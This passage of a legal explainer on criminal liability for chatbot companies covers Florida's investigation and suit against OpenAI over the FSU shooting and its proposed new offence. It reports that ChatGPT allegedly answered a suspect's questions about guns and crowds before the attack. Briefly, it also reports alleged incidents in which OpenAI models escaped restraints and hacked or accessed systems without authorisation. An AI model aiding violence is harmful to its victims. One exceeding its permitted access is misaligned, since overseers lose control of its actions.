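# Criminal liability for chatbot operators: Florida's proposal and other state efforts

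## How a company can be guilty of a crime

A chatbot is a computer program that simulates conversation with a person. Bereaved families in the United States have sued the companies behind chatbots, and some states now want to prosecute those companies too. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) links the Florida disputes to a suicide, a mass shooting at a university and a double murder, in which a chatbot allegedly gave the user information or guidance on causing harm. Florida also has a proposal for a new criminal offence. New Hampshire already has a narrower law in force, and Tennessee considered a felony (a serious crime) before settling for a study. In all of these efforts, states are building on, or trying to get round, much older rules about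 when a company can be guilty of a crime.

More than one company may be involved in providing a chatbot. The developer trains the model that generates the text, and the operator makes the chatbot available to users. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, whereas a bank that uses another firm's model on its customer-service page is only an operator. State legislatures have mostly targeted operators. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven states that had passed laws on chatbot safety and transparency by June 2026, and all of those laws put the duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, regardless of whose model it uses.

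The laws differ more over which chatbots they cover. A companion chatbot simulates an ongoing personal relationship with its user, often as a friend or lover. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions, drafts letters and writes code, though a lonely user can also treat it as a companion. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any public service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not its designers intended it as a companion.

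### Criminal and civil cases

People who believe that a chatbot has harmed them or a relative can bring a civil suit. Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following long exchanges with a character on Character AI, a companion app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed much of the suit to proceed. According to Rinkerman, Conway accepted that the app could count as a product under product liability law and that the defendants owed a duty of care sufficient for a negligence claim. Garcia did not have to allege that anyone at the company meant to harm her son. A civil plaintiff normally wins by showing that her account is more likely true than not, and she usually receives money.

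Ordinarily, only the government can bring a criminal case, and the prosecutor, not the victim, decides whether to file charges. (A state can also sue in civil court, as Florida did in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.) The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, the most demanding standard in American law. A company cannot go to prison, but the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 overview of federal law, lists fines, probation, restitution to victims, confiscation of property and exclusion from some kinds of business as possible penalties. For a company that exists to commit crimes, the federal sentencing guidelines recommend a fine large enough to take everything it owns. Employees who took part can also be prosecuted and sent to prison.

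A criminal conviction also carries a stigma. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on crime and generative AI, explains that criminal law deals with conduct that society regards as morally blameworthy. A large company might fear a conviction more than a civil settlement, even if the settlement cost more than the fine.

### The ladder of mental states

Criminal guilt normally requires a forbidden act and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Each state writes its own criminal code, but many legislatures have borrowed from the *Model Penal Code*. Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains that the Code is a model that states adopt in whole or in part, and is not itself law. The Code grades mental states from purpose down to negligence, with strict liability, which requires no mental state, below them.

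Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to attack a neighbour, and the user does so. The table compares cases in which the manager in charge of the chatbot had different states of mind.

| Mental state | What the prosecutor must prove | Chatbot illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The defendant's conscious object was to bring about the result | The manager wants attacks to happen and sets up the chatbot to urge them |
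| Knowledge | The defendant was aware that the result was practically certain | The manager reads the conversation, is sure that the attack will follow, and leaves the chatbot running |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Testers report that the chatbot often endorses violent plans; the manager reads the report and launches on schedule |
| Criminal negligence | The defendant should have been aware of such a risk | Nobody tests for violent replies, though any careful company would, and the danger never occurs to the manager |
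| Strict liability | The forbidden act or result, and nothing about anyone's mind | A statute makes it an offence to operate a chatbot that encourages violence; the company tested with care and had no idea |

Recklessness and criminal negligence both require a gross departure from proper conduct, so an ordinary slip is not enough for either. Only recklessness requires that the defendant was aware of the risk, which gives internal documents great weight. The awkward result is that a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly creates evidence that it knew of a danger, while one that never looks may be guilty of negligence at most. The Code partly closes this gap for offences that require knowledge of a fact. Awareness of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless the defendant actually believed that it did not.

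If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness, so a legislature that wants a chatbot offence to cover negligence must say so in the statute. The Code allows strict liability only for minor infractions and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. Federal food and drug law has a well-known example of strict liability. An executive with the authority to prevent a violation can be guilty of it without having taken part, according to the Congressional Research Service.

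### Helping someone else commit a crime

If a chatbot's user shoots someone, a prosecutor who wants to charge the company may turn to accomplice liability, under which one person is guilty of a crime that another carries out. Under federal law, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), an accomplice must take an affirmative act to further the crime and intend to facilitate it. State statutes, including Florida's, have their own wording.

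The act can be as small as offering words of encouragement, and the help need not relate to every part of the crime. Intent is much harder to prove. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938, in a formula that courts still repeat, that an accomplice must take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about". A person can have this intent despite misgivings. In the case of Justus Rosemond, who had joined a marijuana sale at which someone fired a gun, the Court reasoned that a person who joins a drug deal knowing that a confederate will be armed intends an armed drug deal. But he must know about the gun early enough to walk away.

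Companies that sell to the general public know that some customers will misuse what they buy. That knowledge alone does not make them accomplices, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The justices had "little doubt" that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew about them (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), but they ruled unanimously against Mexico. Knowledge and indifference did not amount to participation, and failing to impose controls on dealers would rarely count as help unless the company had a separate legal duty to act. Although the suit was civil, the Court applied the criminal law of complicity.

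The opinion compares two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical physician bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more and ignored official warnings, and the Court upheld its conviction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), social media companies knew that supporters of the Islamic State group were using their platforms and did too little to remove them. The Court threw out the claim because the companies had offered a general service and then remained passive.

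A general-purpose chatbot looks more like Twitter than like the pharmacy because it serves everyone on the same terms and is used mostly for lawful purposes. The comparison is weaker in one respect, since Twitter's users wrote the terrorist material, while the chatbot generates the encouraging words. If those words count as the company's own act, the company did more than fail to intervene, but it would still need to have intended the crime.

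### Whose acts and thoughts count as the company's

Open Casebook observes that a corporation has no mind to be guilty and no body to imprison. For centuries, English and American judges held that corporations could not commit crimes. The modern solution is attribution, which treats the acts and knowledge of people inside a company as the company's own.

Federal courts use a rule from the law of civil damages, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The U.S. Supreme Court brought it into criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's managers had agreed to carry sugar from New York to Detroit for 18 cents per 100 pounds, and illegally rebated the difference from the published rate of 23 cents. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $1,000 on each of six counts and the railroad $18,000 on each, $108,000 in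 all. The railroad's lawyers argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders. The justices upheld it because corporations by then conducted most interstate commerce, and the old doctrine that a corporation cannot commit a crime would have left them beyond punishment.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a company is guilty of a federal crime if an employee or agent commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be guilty even if the employee is junior or the company had expressly forbidden the conduct.

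The *Model Penal Code* is narrower. For most serious crimes, it requires that the board of directors or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. State laws vary, and the differences could decide a case. New York's rule, in *N.Y. Penal Law Section 20.20*, is close to the Code's, with wider liability for lesser offences. The Tennessee statute, which PocketLaw's *Corporate Liability* reproduces, replaces "recklessly tolerated" with "knowingly tolerated". Under the *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024), the conduct of any agent acting within the scope of their job is generally enough. If an engineer recklessly switched off a safety filter, New Jersey could attribute that to the company directly, while a Tennessee prosecutor bringing a felony charge would normally also need to show that a senior manager knew about it.

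All of these rules depend on a guilty individual, and in a large organisation there may not be one. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest, while a colleague knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. The disputed doctrine of collective knowledge addresses this problem by treating the combined knowledge of all the employees as the company's knowledge.

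The leading case on collective knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On each of thirty-one occasions, a customer, James McDonough, had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had filed none of the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all", and that jurors could find a wilful violation in "flagrant organizational indifference". The appeals court approved both instructions.

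Nyquist and colleagues play down the case, arguing that the conviction rested on one head teller who, according to a witness, had deliberately left a report unfiled because McDonough was "a good customer". But that head teller was tried alongside the bank for aiding the offence and was acquitted. The appeals court also thought that jurors could see flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask questions.

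Courts have often accepted, at least in principle, that a company knows what its employees collectively know, but they have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty intent. When federal prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric with wilful safety violations, the judge let the indictment stand although the grand jury had heard a collective theory of guilt. At trial, he told the jurors that they must find a particular employee who had acted wilfully. In December 2025 senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only where they could also charge an individual, a policy that does not bind the states.

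At an AI company, one team could easily know that the chatbot becomes more compliant in long conversations while another knows that distressed teenagers have the longest ones. Combining what the two teams know gives the company knowledge of a serious risk. But recklessness also requires a conscious decision to disregard that risk, and nobody on either team has made one.

### A reply that nobody chose

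With chatbots the problem starts earlier, because the harmful words have no author in the usual sense. A developer trains a model on huge amounts of text, adjusting up to trillions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Further training makes helpful answers more likely and dangerous ones less likely, and the operator may add written instructions and filters. When a user sends a message, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. Everything earlier in the conversation affects each prediction, so a long exchange can lead to replies that no tester saw. The same question may produce a different answer next time, and Just Security points out that nobody may be able to reproduce the answer at issue.

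If an employee had typed the same words to the same user, the prosecutor could identify a person who acted within the job and examine that person's state of mind. A chatbot is neither an employee nor a legal person. In the *Model Penal Code*, "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. A chatbot therefore cannot commit a crime that the law then attributes to the company. Florida's proposed offence, for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, is an attempt to deal with this obstacle.

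This has been less of an obstacle in civil law. Just Security cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. But the claim was negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require a guilty mind. Even if a criminal court treated a chatbot's reply as the company's own act, the prosecutor would still have to prove the mental state the offence requires, and no employee wrote the reply or read it before the user did.

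Unless the offence carries strict liability, prosecutors must therefore look to decisions that people made, such as releasing the model, loosening a filter or setting aside a warning. Merely failing to add a safeguard is harder to prosecute, because under the Code an omission is a crime only where a law imposes a duty to act. The new state chatbot laws may impose such duties. Just Security rates developers' risk of conviction under existing doctrine as low, but suggests that a developer might be convicted if it received repeated, credible warnings that a model was contributing to specific, imminent and serious harm, and deliberately chose not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards.

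## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, appears to be the first American prosecutor to investigate a chatbot company over a killing in which the suspect had used its chatbot. His investigation began with a mass shooting and has expanded to a second case. He has also filed a civil suit.

### The shooting and the chat logs

On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire near the student union of Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee and killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba. News reports differ on whether he wounded five or six people. According to the Tallahassee Police Department's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), gunfire injured five people, and a sixth was hurt while running away.

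The suspect is Phoenix Ikner, then a twenty-year-old student at the university. He faces two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). His trial was due to start in October 2026 but has been delayed until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). Florida could therefore charge OpenAI before a jury decides whether Ikner is guilty.

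Lawyers in the murder case have put more than 200 AI messages into evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Reporters at the Florida Phoenix, a news site, reviewed a much longer record of more than 13,000 messages, which Caputo (2026) summarises in *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*. For about a year Ikner had treated ChatGPT as a confidant, asking about his looks and his weight and writing that he felt unwanted. The night before the shooting he asked whether suicide was a sin. The next day he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, how many victims it takes to attract national coverage, when the student union was busiest and how to operate his guns. ChatGPT answered the question about his guns about three minutes before the attack.

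Ikner does not announce a plan in any of the messages that Caputo quotes. *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*, an Agence France-Presse report published in The Star, gives a more damaging version, in which he asked which weapon and ammunition would best suit his attack. A human reader would almost certainly have understood his intent from a question worded that way. But if he used a series of separate questions, a student, a gun owner or a novelist might have asked any one of them, and the danger would be apparent only to someone who read them together.

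The order of Ikner's questions also matters, and accounts of it differ. Caputo places the question about a shooting at FSU shortly after 9 a.m., about two hours before the attack, and the questions about coverage, guns and crowds after it. By his account, ChatGPT gave the practical answers after Ikner had raised the subject of a massacre on his own campus. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the civil suit, places that question after the other exchanges. This order makes the practical answers look more innocent, which the state can't have intended.

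### The investigation and its subpoenas

Uthmeier announced a first investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, citing harm to children as well as the shooting (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). On 21 April, after prosecutors had initially reviewed the chat logs, he announced a criminal investigation. He told reporters that ChatGPT had "offered significant advice to the shooter" (Central Florida Public Media, *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal*, 2026). If a person had been at the other end of the screen, he added, "we would be charging them with murder". He acknowledged that ChatGPT is not a person and that he was entering uncharted territory, but noted that holding corporations liable for crimes was not new.

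According to Caputo, Uthmeier planned two subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. One was for Ikner's account information. The other concerned OpenAI's staff and policies, and its purpose was to find out "what people knew". The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what prosecutors demanded:

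- all policies and internal training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users' threats to harm themselves or others
- the same for cooperation with the police, including the reporting of possible past, present or future crimes
- organisation charts of executives and senior managers on three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting
- a list of all employees working on ChatGPT, with their departments and roles
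- everything that OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting

The organisation charts and staff lists would help prosecutors find individuals whose acts and knowledge they could attribute to the company. The list of requested records does not include safety-test results or internal messages about risk, which would be the most direct evidence that somebody at OpenAI saw a danger and disregarded it. Prosecutors may have asked for those later.

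OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told reporters that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information available from many public sources, and that "it did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She also said that after learning of the shooting, the company found an account it believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

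Six days after announcing the criminal investigation, Uthmeier extended it to the deaths of Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, two doctoral students at the University of South Florida (USF) in Tampa. Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, faces two counts of first-degree murder. Prosecutors opposing his release on bail filed extracts from his ChatGPT conversations, which began three days before the students disappeared. The extracts include questions about concealing a body, altering a car's identification number and whether neighbours would hear a gun (Caputo, 2026, *Uthmeier expands criminal AI investigation to USF murders*).

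The questions that Abugharbieh allegedly asked after the deaths fit a different offence, accessory after the fact. In Florida, a person who helps a killer only after the killing can be charged with that offence but is not an accomplice to murder. Prosecutors would have to find someone at OpenAI who knew of the crime and intended to help the offender escape detection or punishment.

### The civil suit and the injunction request

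On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier sued several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state's lawyers use the language of criminal law, writing that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killings in Florida, but they don't have to prove any of their claims beyond reasonable doubt. Most of their quotations from Ikner's chats come from a lawsuit by a victim's widow.

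The suit then spent the summer in federal court. OpenAI had moved it there on the ground that the complaint relied on a federal law protecting children's data, and it went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. Florida asked her to send it back to state court, arguing that every claim rested on state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that by 10 September the judge had agreed and sent it back.

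On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, while the suit continues, bar OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Many of the grounds have little to do with what ChatGPT said to Ikner. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion relies on OpenAI's alleged collection of data from children under thirteen and on incidents in which its models escaped their restraints while carrying out tasks, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

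As of early December 2026, Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees. The criminal investigation was still open in June, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. The most recent entry in Digital Policy Alert's online tracker, *Florida Attorney General filed motion for temporary injunction against OpenAI* (2026), dated 28 September, lists the motion as "under deliberation". A later ruling or charge could have attracted little notice, but that seems unlikely in such a prominent case.

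### Who at OpenAI intended the shooting?

Uthmeier's office has named aiding and abetting as the possible basis for a charge. Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes applies to anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence that somebody then commits or attempts. That person is a principal, as guilty as the direct offender, even if they were not at the scene. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, the defendant must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have done or said something that was intended to help or encourage the crime and did so.

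Prosecutors could easily prove that a crime took place, since two men are dead. The state would have to prove the murders at OpenAI's trial, but it does not have to convict Ikner first.

Whether anyone aided or counselled the crime is more debatable. The word "counsels" fairly describes answering a man's questions about guns and crowds on the morning of an attack. OpenAI's point that the information was public doesn't defeat this element, since help can count even if the killer could have found it elsewhere. Nor does the denial of encouragement, because the statute also covers assistance. But the words came from software, so the state would have to persuade a court either that ChatGPT's answers were OpenAI's own acts or that releasing and running the chatbot was the assistance.

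The charge would probably fail on intent. Nobody has publicly identified an employee who knew of Ikner before the shooting, let alone one who wanted him to carry it out. OpenAI says it linked him to an account only afterwards. Uthmeier's comparison with a human being makes this difficulty easy to miss. A gun-shop clerk who explains a safety catch to a stranger commits no crime. But if the stranger had just asked how the country would react to a massacre at the local university, a jury might infer that the clerk understood what was coming and meant to help. That inference depends on the clerk having heard the question, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have seen Ikner's question.

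Prosecutors might reply that the help was deliberate because OpenAI designed ChatGPT to help its users and keep them talking, but wanting a product to be helpful in general is very different from wanting a particular murder to happen.

Laura Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist who has represented a mass shooter, thinks existing law cannot reach the company. Her argument in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) relies on *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case about the owner of a telephone answering service. Lauria knew that some of his customers were prostitutes taking calls from clients through the service, and he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The court held that his knowing assistance was not a crime, because he had no stake in the prostitution and charged those customers no more than anyone else. Sheppard expects AI developers to raise the same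 defence, no matter how foreseeable an occasional tragedy is.

*Lauria* is less helpful to OpenAI than that summary suggests. The crime in that case was minor, and the court said that a supplier's intent could sometimes be inferred from the seriousness of the offence, and murder is among the most serious. Even so, the inference requires a supplier who knows what the customer is doing. Lauria knew, but no one has shown that OpenAI did. *Lauria* is also a California case, so it does not bind a Florida judge.

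OpenAI's lawyers would surely cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, but both were civil cases about federal statutes, so a Florida court interpreting section 777.011 could depart from them.

Florida's case is stronger than either of those suits in one way, because the state can point to a named suspect, a timestamped log and the chatbot's answers about the guns and the place. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* were relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. They did not allege that the attackers had used Twitter, Facebook or YouTube to plan it, and the justices put great weight on the lack of that connection. Mexico similarly could not point to specific illegal gun sales that the manufacturers had assisted.

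But general knowledge of criminal use was not enough in either suit, and Florida has shown nothing more specific so far. In *Taamneh*, the justices left some room to hold a provider liable if it supplies unusually dangerous goods or serves a wrongdoer in an unusual way. Florida could argue that a chatbot does this when it tailors its answers to a man preparing an attack. This is the state's best argument on this charge, but it doesn't settle who intended the crime.

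### Manslaughter by culpable negligence

A manslaughter charge would not require proof of intent to kill. Under section 782.07 of the Florida Statutes, a person who causes a death by "culpable negligence" commits manslaughter, a felony. Florida's standard jury instruction requires more than ordinary carelessness. The defendant must have shown "an utter disregard for the safety of others" and followed a course of conduct that they knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. "Should have known" is broader than the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness, though the requirement of utter disregard brings the standard closer to it.

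Law professors who spoke to Agence France-Presse also thought negligence or recklessness would be the most plausible basis for a charge. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah said a clear-cut case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and perhaps did not take them seriously enough. He added that prosecutors could in theory succeed without such documents, but that it would be difficult in practice. Brandon Garrett of Duke University said regulation would be "a much more sensible system".

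In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, Ramsden and Loring (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, are more open to a prosecution. They argue that an AI system's autonomy does not protect a developer that knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. As a model for the evidence, they point to a civil case in New Mexico, where a jury found Meta liable for harm to children after seeing evidence that the company received repeated warnings about specific failures and kept the design choices responsible. Ramsden and Loring suspect that Florida's prosecutors are looking for a similar record at OpenAI, and say that nobody yet knows whether one exists.

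Florida's civil complaint indicates what evidence the state has so far. Its lawyers quote OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". They also allege that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of a later model, GPT-4o, to beat Google by a day, and compressed months of safety testing into a week. According to the complaint, Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

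These allegations are serious, but they don't amount to a manslaughter case. The state has yet to prove them, and many come from press reports. The 2023 report also described training that made GPT-4 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content. A defence lawyer would present that training as evidence against utter disregard. The complaint lists five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", but Ikner isn't among them. Unless the logs show that he used it too, its rushed launch has no established connection with the shooting.

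The word "likely" may cause even more trouble. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida alone, according to the state, so OpenAI could be almost certain that someone would eventually ask for help with a violent crime, even though any one conversation was extremely unlikely to end in a death. A prosecutor would ask the jury to consider the product as a whole, while the defence would focus on Ikner's conversation. The same disagreement could arise over cars or kitchen knives, but the law does not usually treat selling them as culpable negligence. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence of a narrower danger, such as an automated alert about Ikner's account that staff ignored, or a test showing that ChatGPT kept answering questions about guns after a user had raised the subject of a mass shooting. The test would be stronger evidence if a manager had read the results and done nothing.

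The USF case might suit the prosecution better on this point, because OpenAI could not easily claim that the danger had never occurred to it. Uthmeier had announced his first investigation, and publicly linked ChatGPT to the FSU shooting, a week before Limon and Bristy were reported missing. But a week is little time to redesign a product, and many of the questions in the published extracts are about concealment, which could not have caused the deaths.

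Causation is a separate element with two parts under Florida law. The prosecution must normally show that the deaths would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that they were within the danger that the conduct created. The first part would be difficult to prove. Investigators say that Ikner used his stepmother's former service weapon, so he already had access to a gun, and he could have found ChatGPT's answers elsewhere. The final exchange, whose timing looks very bad for OpenAI, was about a shotgun, but according to the state's own complaint a handgun killed both men. ChatGPT had also explained how to operate the handgun, but jurors would have to be sure that Ikner could not or would not have gone ahead without that help. The prosecution might instead argue that OpenAI should have noticed the conversations and warned the police, but it would have to establish a legal duty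 to do so.

The second part of the test is whether Ikner's own decision to kill breaks the causal chain between OpenAI and the deaths. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for what another freely chose to do, but they sometimes allow it. In 2024, two Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their fifteen-year-old son murdered four students at his school. But the Crumbleys had given the boy access to a gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them a violent drawing he had made. Florida would need to show that OpenAI had similar knowledge of Ikner and a similarly specific warning about him, or persuade a court that a company can be guilty of manslaughter without them.

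If prosecutors could not prove that OpenAI caused a death, they might charge it under Florida law with the lesser offence of exposing another person to injury through culpable negligence, a misdemeanour that does not require a death. The state would still have to prove the same gross disregard for safety. The fine would be negligible for OpenAI, though Tokson thinks that even a modest sentence could seriously damage a company's reputation.

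Sheppard has doubts about existing law, but she does not want AI companies to escape it. She suggests that legislators could let prosecutors rely on the functional equivalent of a guilty mind when a chatbot receives every indication that a crime is coming and still generates answers that help. She admits that this leaves open whom to punish and how. In September 2026, Uthmeier also proposed that the legislature create a new offence for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, as Espy (2026) reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*.

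## Florida's proposed offence for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes

Uthmeier announced his proposal in Tampa on 8 September 2026, while his office was still investigating OpenAI. In a statement quoted in The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), he said that a chatbot "cannot be charged" but argued that the corporation behind it can be. Under existing law, charging a company usually requires finding a guilty person inside it. A new statute could drop or weaken this requirement, and Uthmeier has not said which he wants.

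### Who would be liable, and for what

A company that owned, controlled or distributed an AI product would be liable if the product took part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The proposal also refers to companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, but it is unclear how the two descriptions relate. The Capitolist treats companies with practical control as part of the wider group, whereas CBS News presents them as the state's targets. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* also mentions companies that profit from a system or make it available to users in Florida.

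The difference matters to a company that distributes a chatbot but can't change its answers, as Apple does with ChatGPT through its app store. If the offence requires practical control, Apple is probably safe, but if distribution is enough, Apple could be guilty of a crime because of a conversation on another company's product. Espy reports that the law could also extend to social media companies that use AI in ways that result in crimes.

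News reports also differ on what a chatbot would have to do. CBS News describes products that "aid or abet" crimes, while *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (Green, 2026) describes chatbots that "facilitate or commit" them. A chatbot that telephones pensioners and talks them out of their savings could be said to commit fraud. One that tells a gunman when the student union is busiest facilitates his crime, but a university website that gives the same information might also facilitate it. Using "aid or abet" in the bill could defeat its purpose, because in criminal law those words normally require an intent to help, and a defence lawyer would ask whose intent the state meant to prove.

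The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and monitorship, in which a court orders an outside person to supervise the company. A court might also suspend a convicted company's business in Florida. Uthmeier gave no amounts, and the bill would need to specify them. Florida's general sentencing statute caps the ordinary fine at $15,000 even for the most serious felonies, although a court can instead impose double the offender's gain or the victim's loss. Suspension would be far more serious for OpenAI, and would also cut off the many people in Florida who use ChatGPT lawfully.

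According to The Capitolist, Uthmeier's office did not release the full text or specify what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reports that nobody had drafted the legislation yet. As of early December 2026, no legislator appears to have filed a bill for the regular session that begins in March 2027.

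If the eventual bill did not mention a mental state, judges would probably require one anyway. Florida has not adopted the *Model Penal Code*'s default of recklessness, and in *State v. Giorgetti* (2004) the Florida Supreme Court said it would ordinarily presume that a criminal statute requires knowledge unless the legislature indicated otherwise. Such a statute might therefore be much narrower than Uthmeier intends, and the courts would have to decide what the company must have known.

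### Why the House blocked an earlier AI bill

In 2026, Florida's House of Representatives twice refused to take up a milder measure, Senate Bill 482, which Governor Ron DeSantis promoted as an "AI Bill of Rights". The bill would not have created an offence for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. It would have required operators of companion chatbots to obtain a parent's consent before a minor could open an account, and to let parents read the conversations. Users would have had a right to know when they were talking to a machine. The state's Department of Legal Affairs, which Uthmeier heads, could have imposed civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, but only after giving the company 45 days to correct the problem, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida lawmakers return to tackle AI regulation amid pressure from DeSantis*.

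The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on 4 March (AI Law Wiki, *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*), but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, did not bring it to a vote. Perez is a Republican, like DeSantis, but he sided with President Trump, who wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI. He warned of a "patchwork" of state laws.

DeSantis then called a special session for late April. On the first day, the Senate passed a refiled version by 37 votes to 1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). Perez again declined to take it up, this time for the procedural reason that nobody had filed the bill before the session started (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Session Won't Include AI, Vaccine Bills*, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that he also told reporters AI was "bigger than just one state", though he accepted that Florida would have to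 act if Congress did not.

The House did pass HB 1159, which DeSantis signed in March and which made creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material a second-degree felony. But that law does not set general rules for chatbot companies. To pass Uthmeier's proposal, the House would have to accept state control over the companies themselves, with heavier sanctions than those in the bill it had blocked.

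The proposal's prospects have improved since then. Sam Garrison, who replaced Perez as speaker in November 2026, used his opening speech to urge the House to act quickly on AI (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, 2026). He also announced a committee on advanced technology and digital security (The Miami Focal, *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings*, 2026). But the danger he described was AI that improves itself until humans can no longer control it. Someone worried about that might have little interest in prosecuting a company over a chatbot's answers about guns.

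Separately, Uthmeier wants to work with the Florida Board of Medicine on rules for chatbots that, in his view, practise medicine without a licence. Espy reports that Uthmeier's office has found people who became ill after following a chatbot's recommendations. Unlicensed practice is already a felony in Florida, so this plan may not need a new offence. A prosecutor also would not have to show that the user committed a crime. The dispute would be over whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question about symptoms.

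### Three ways to write the offence

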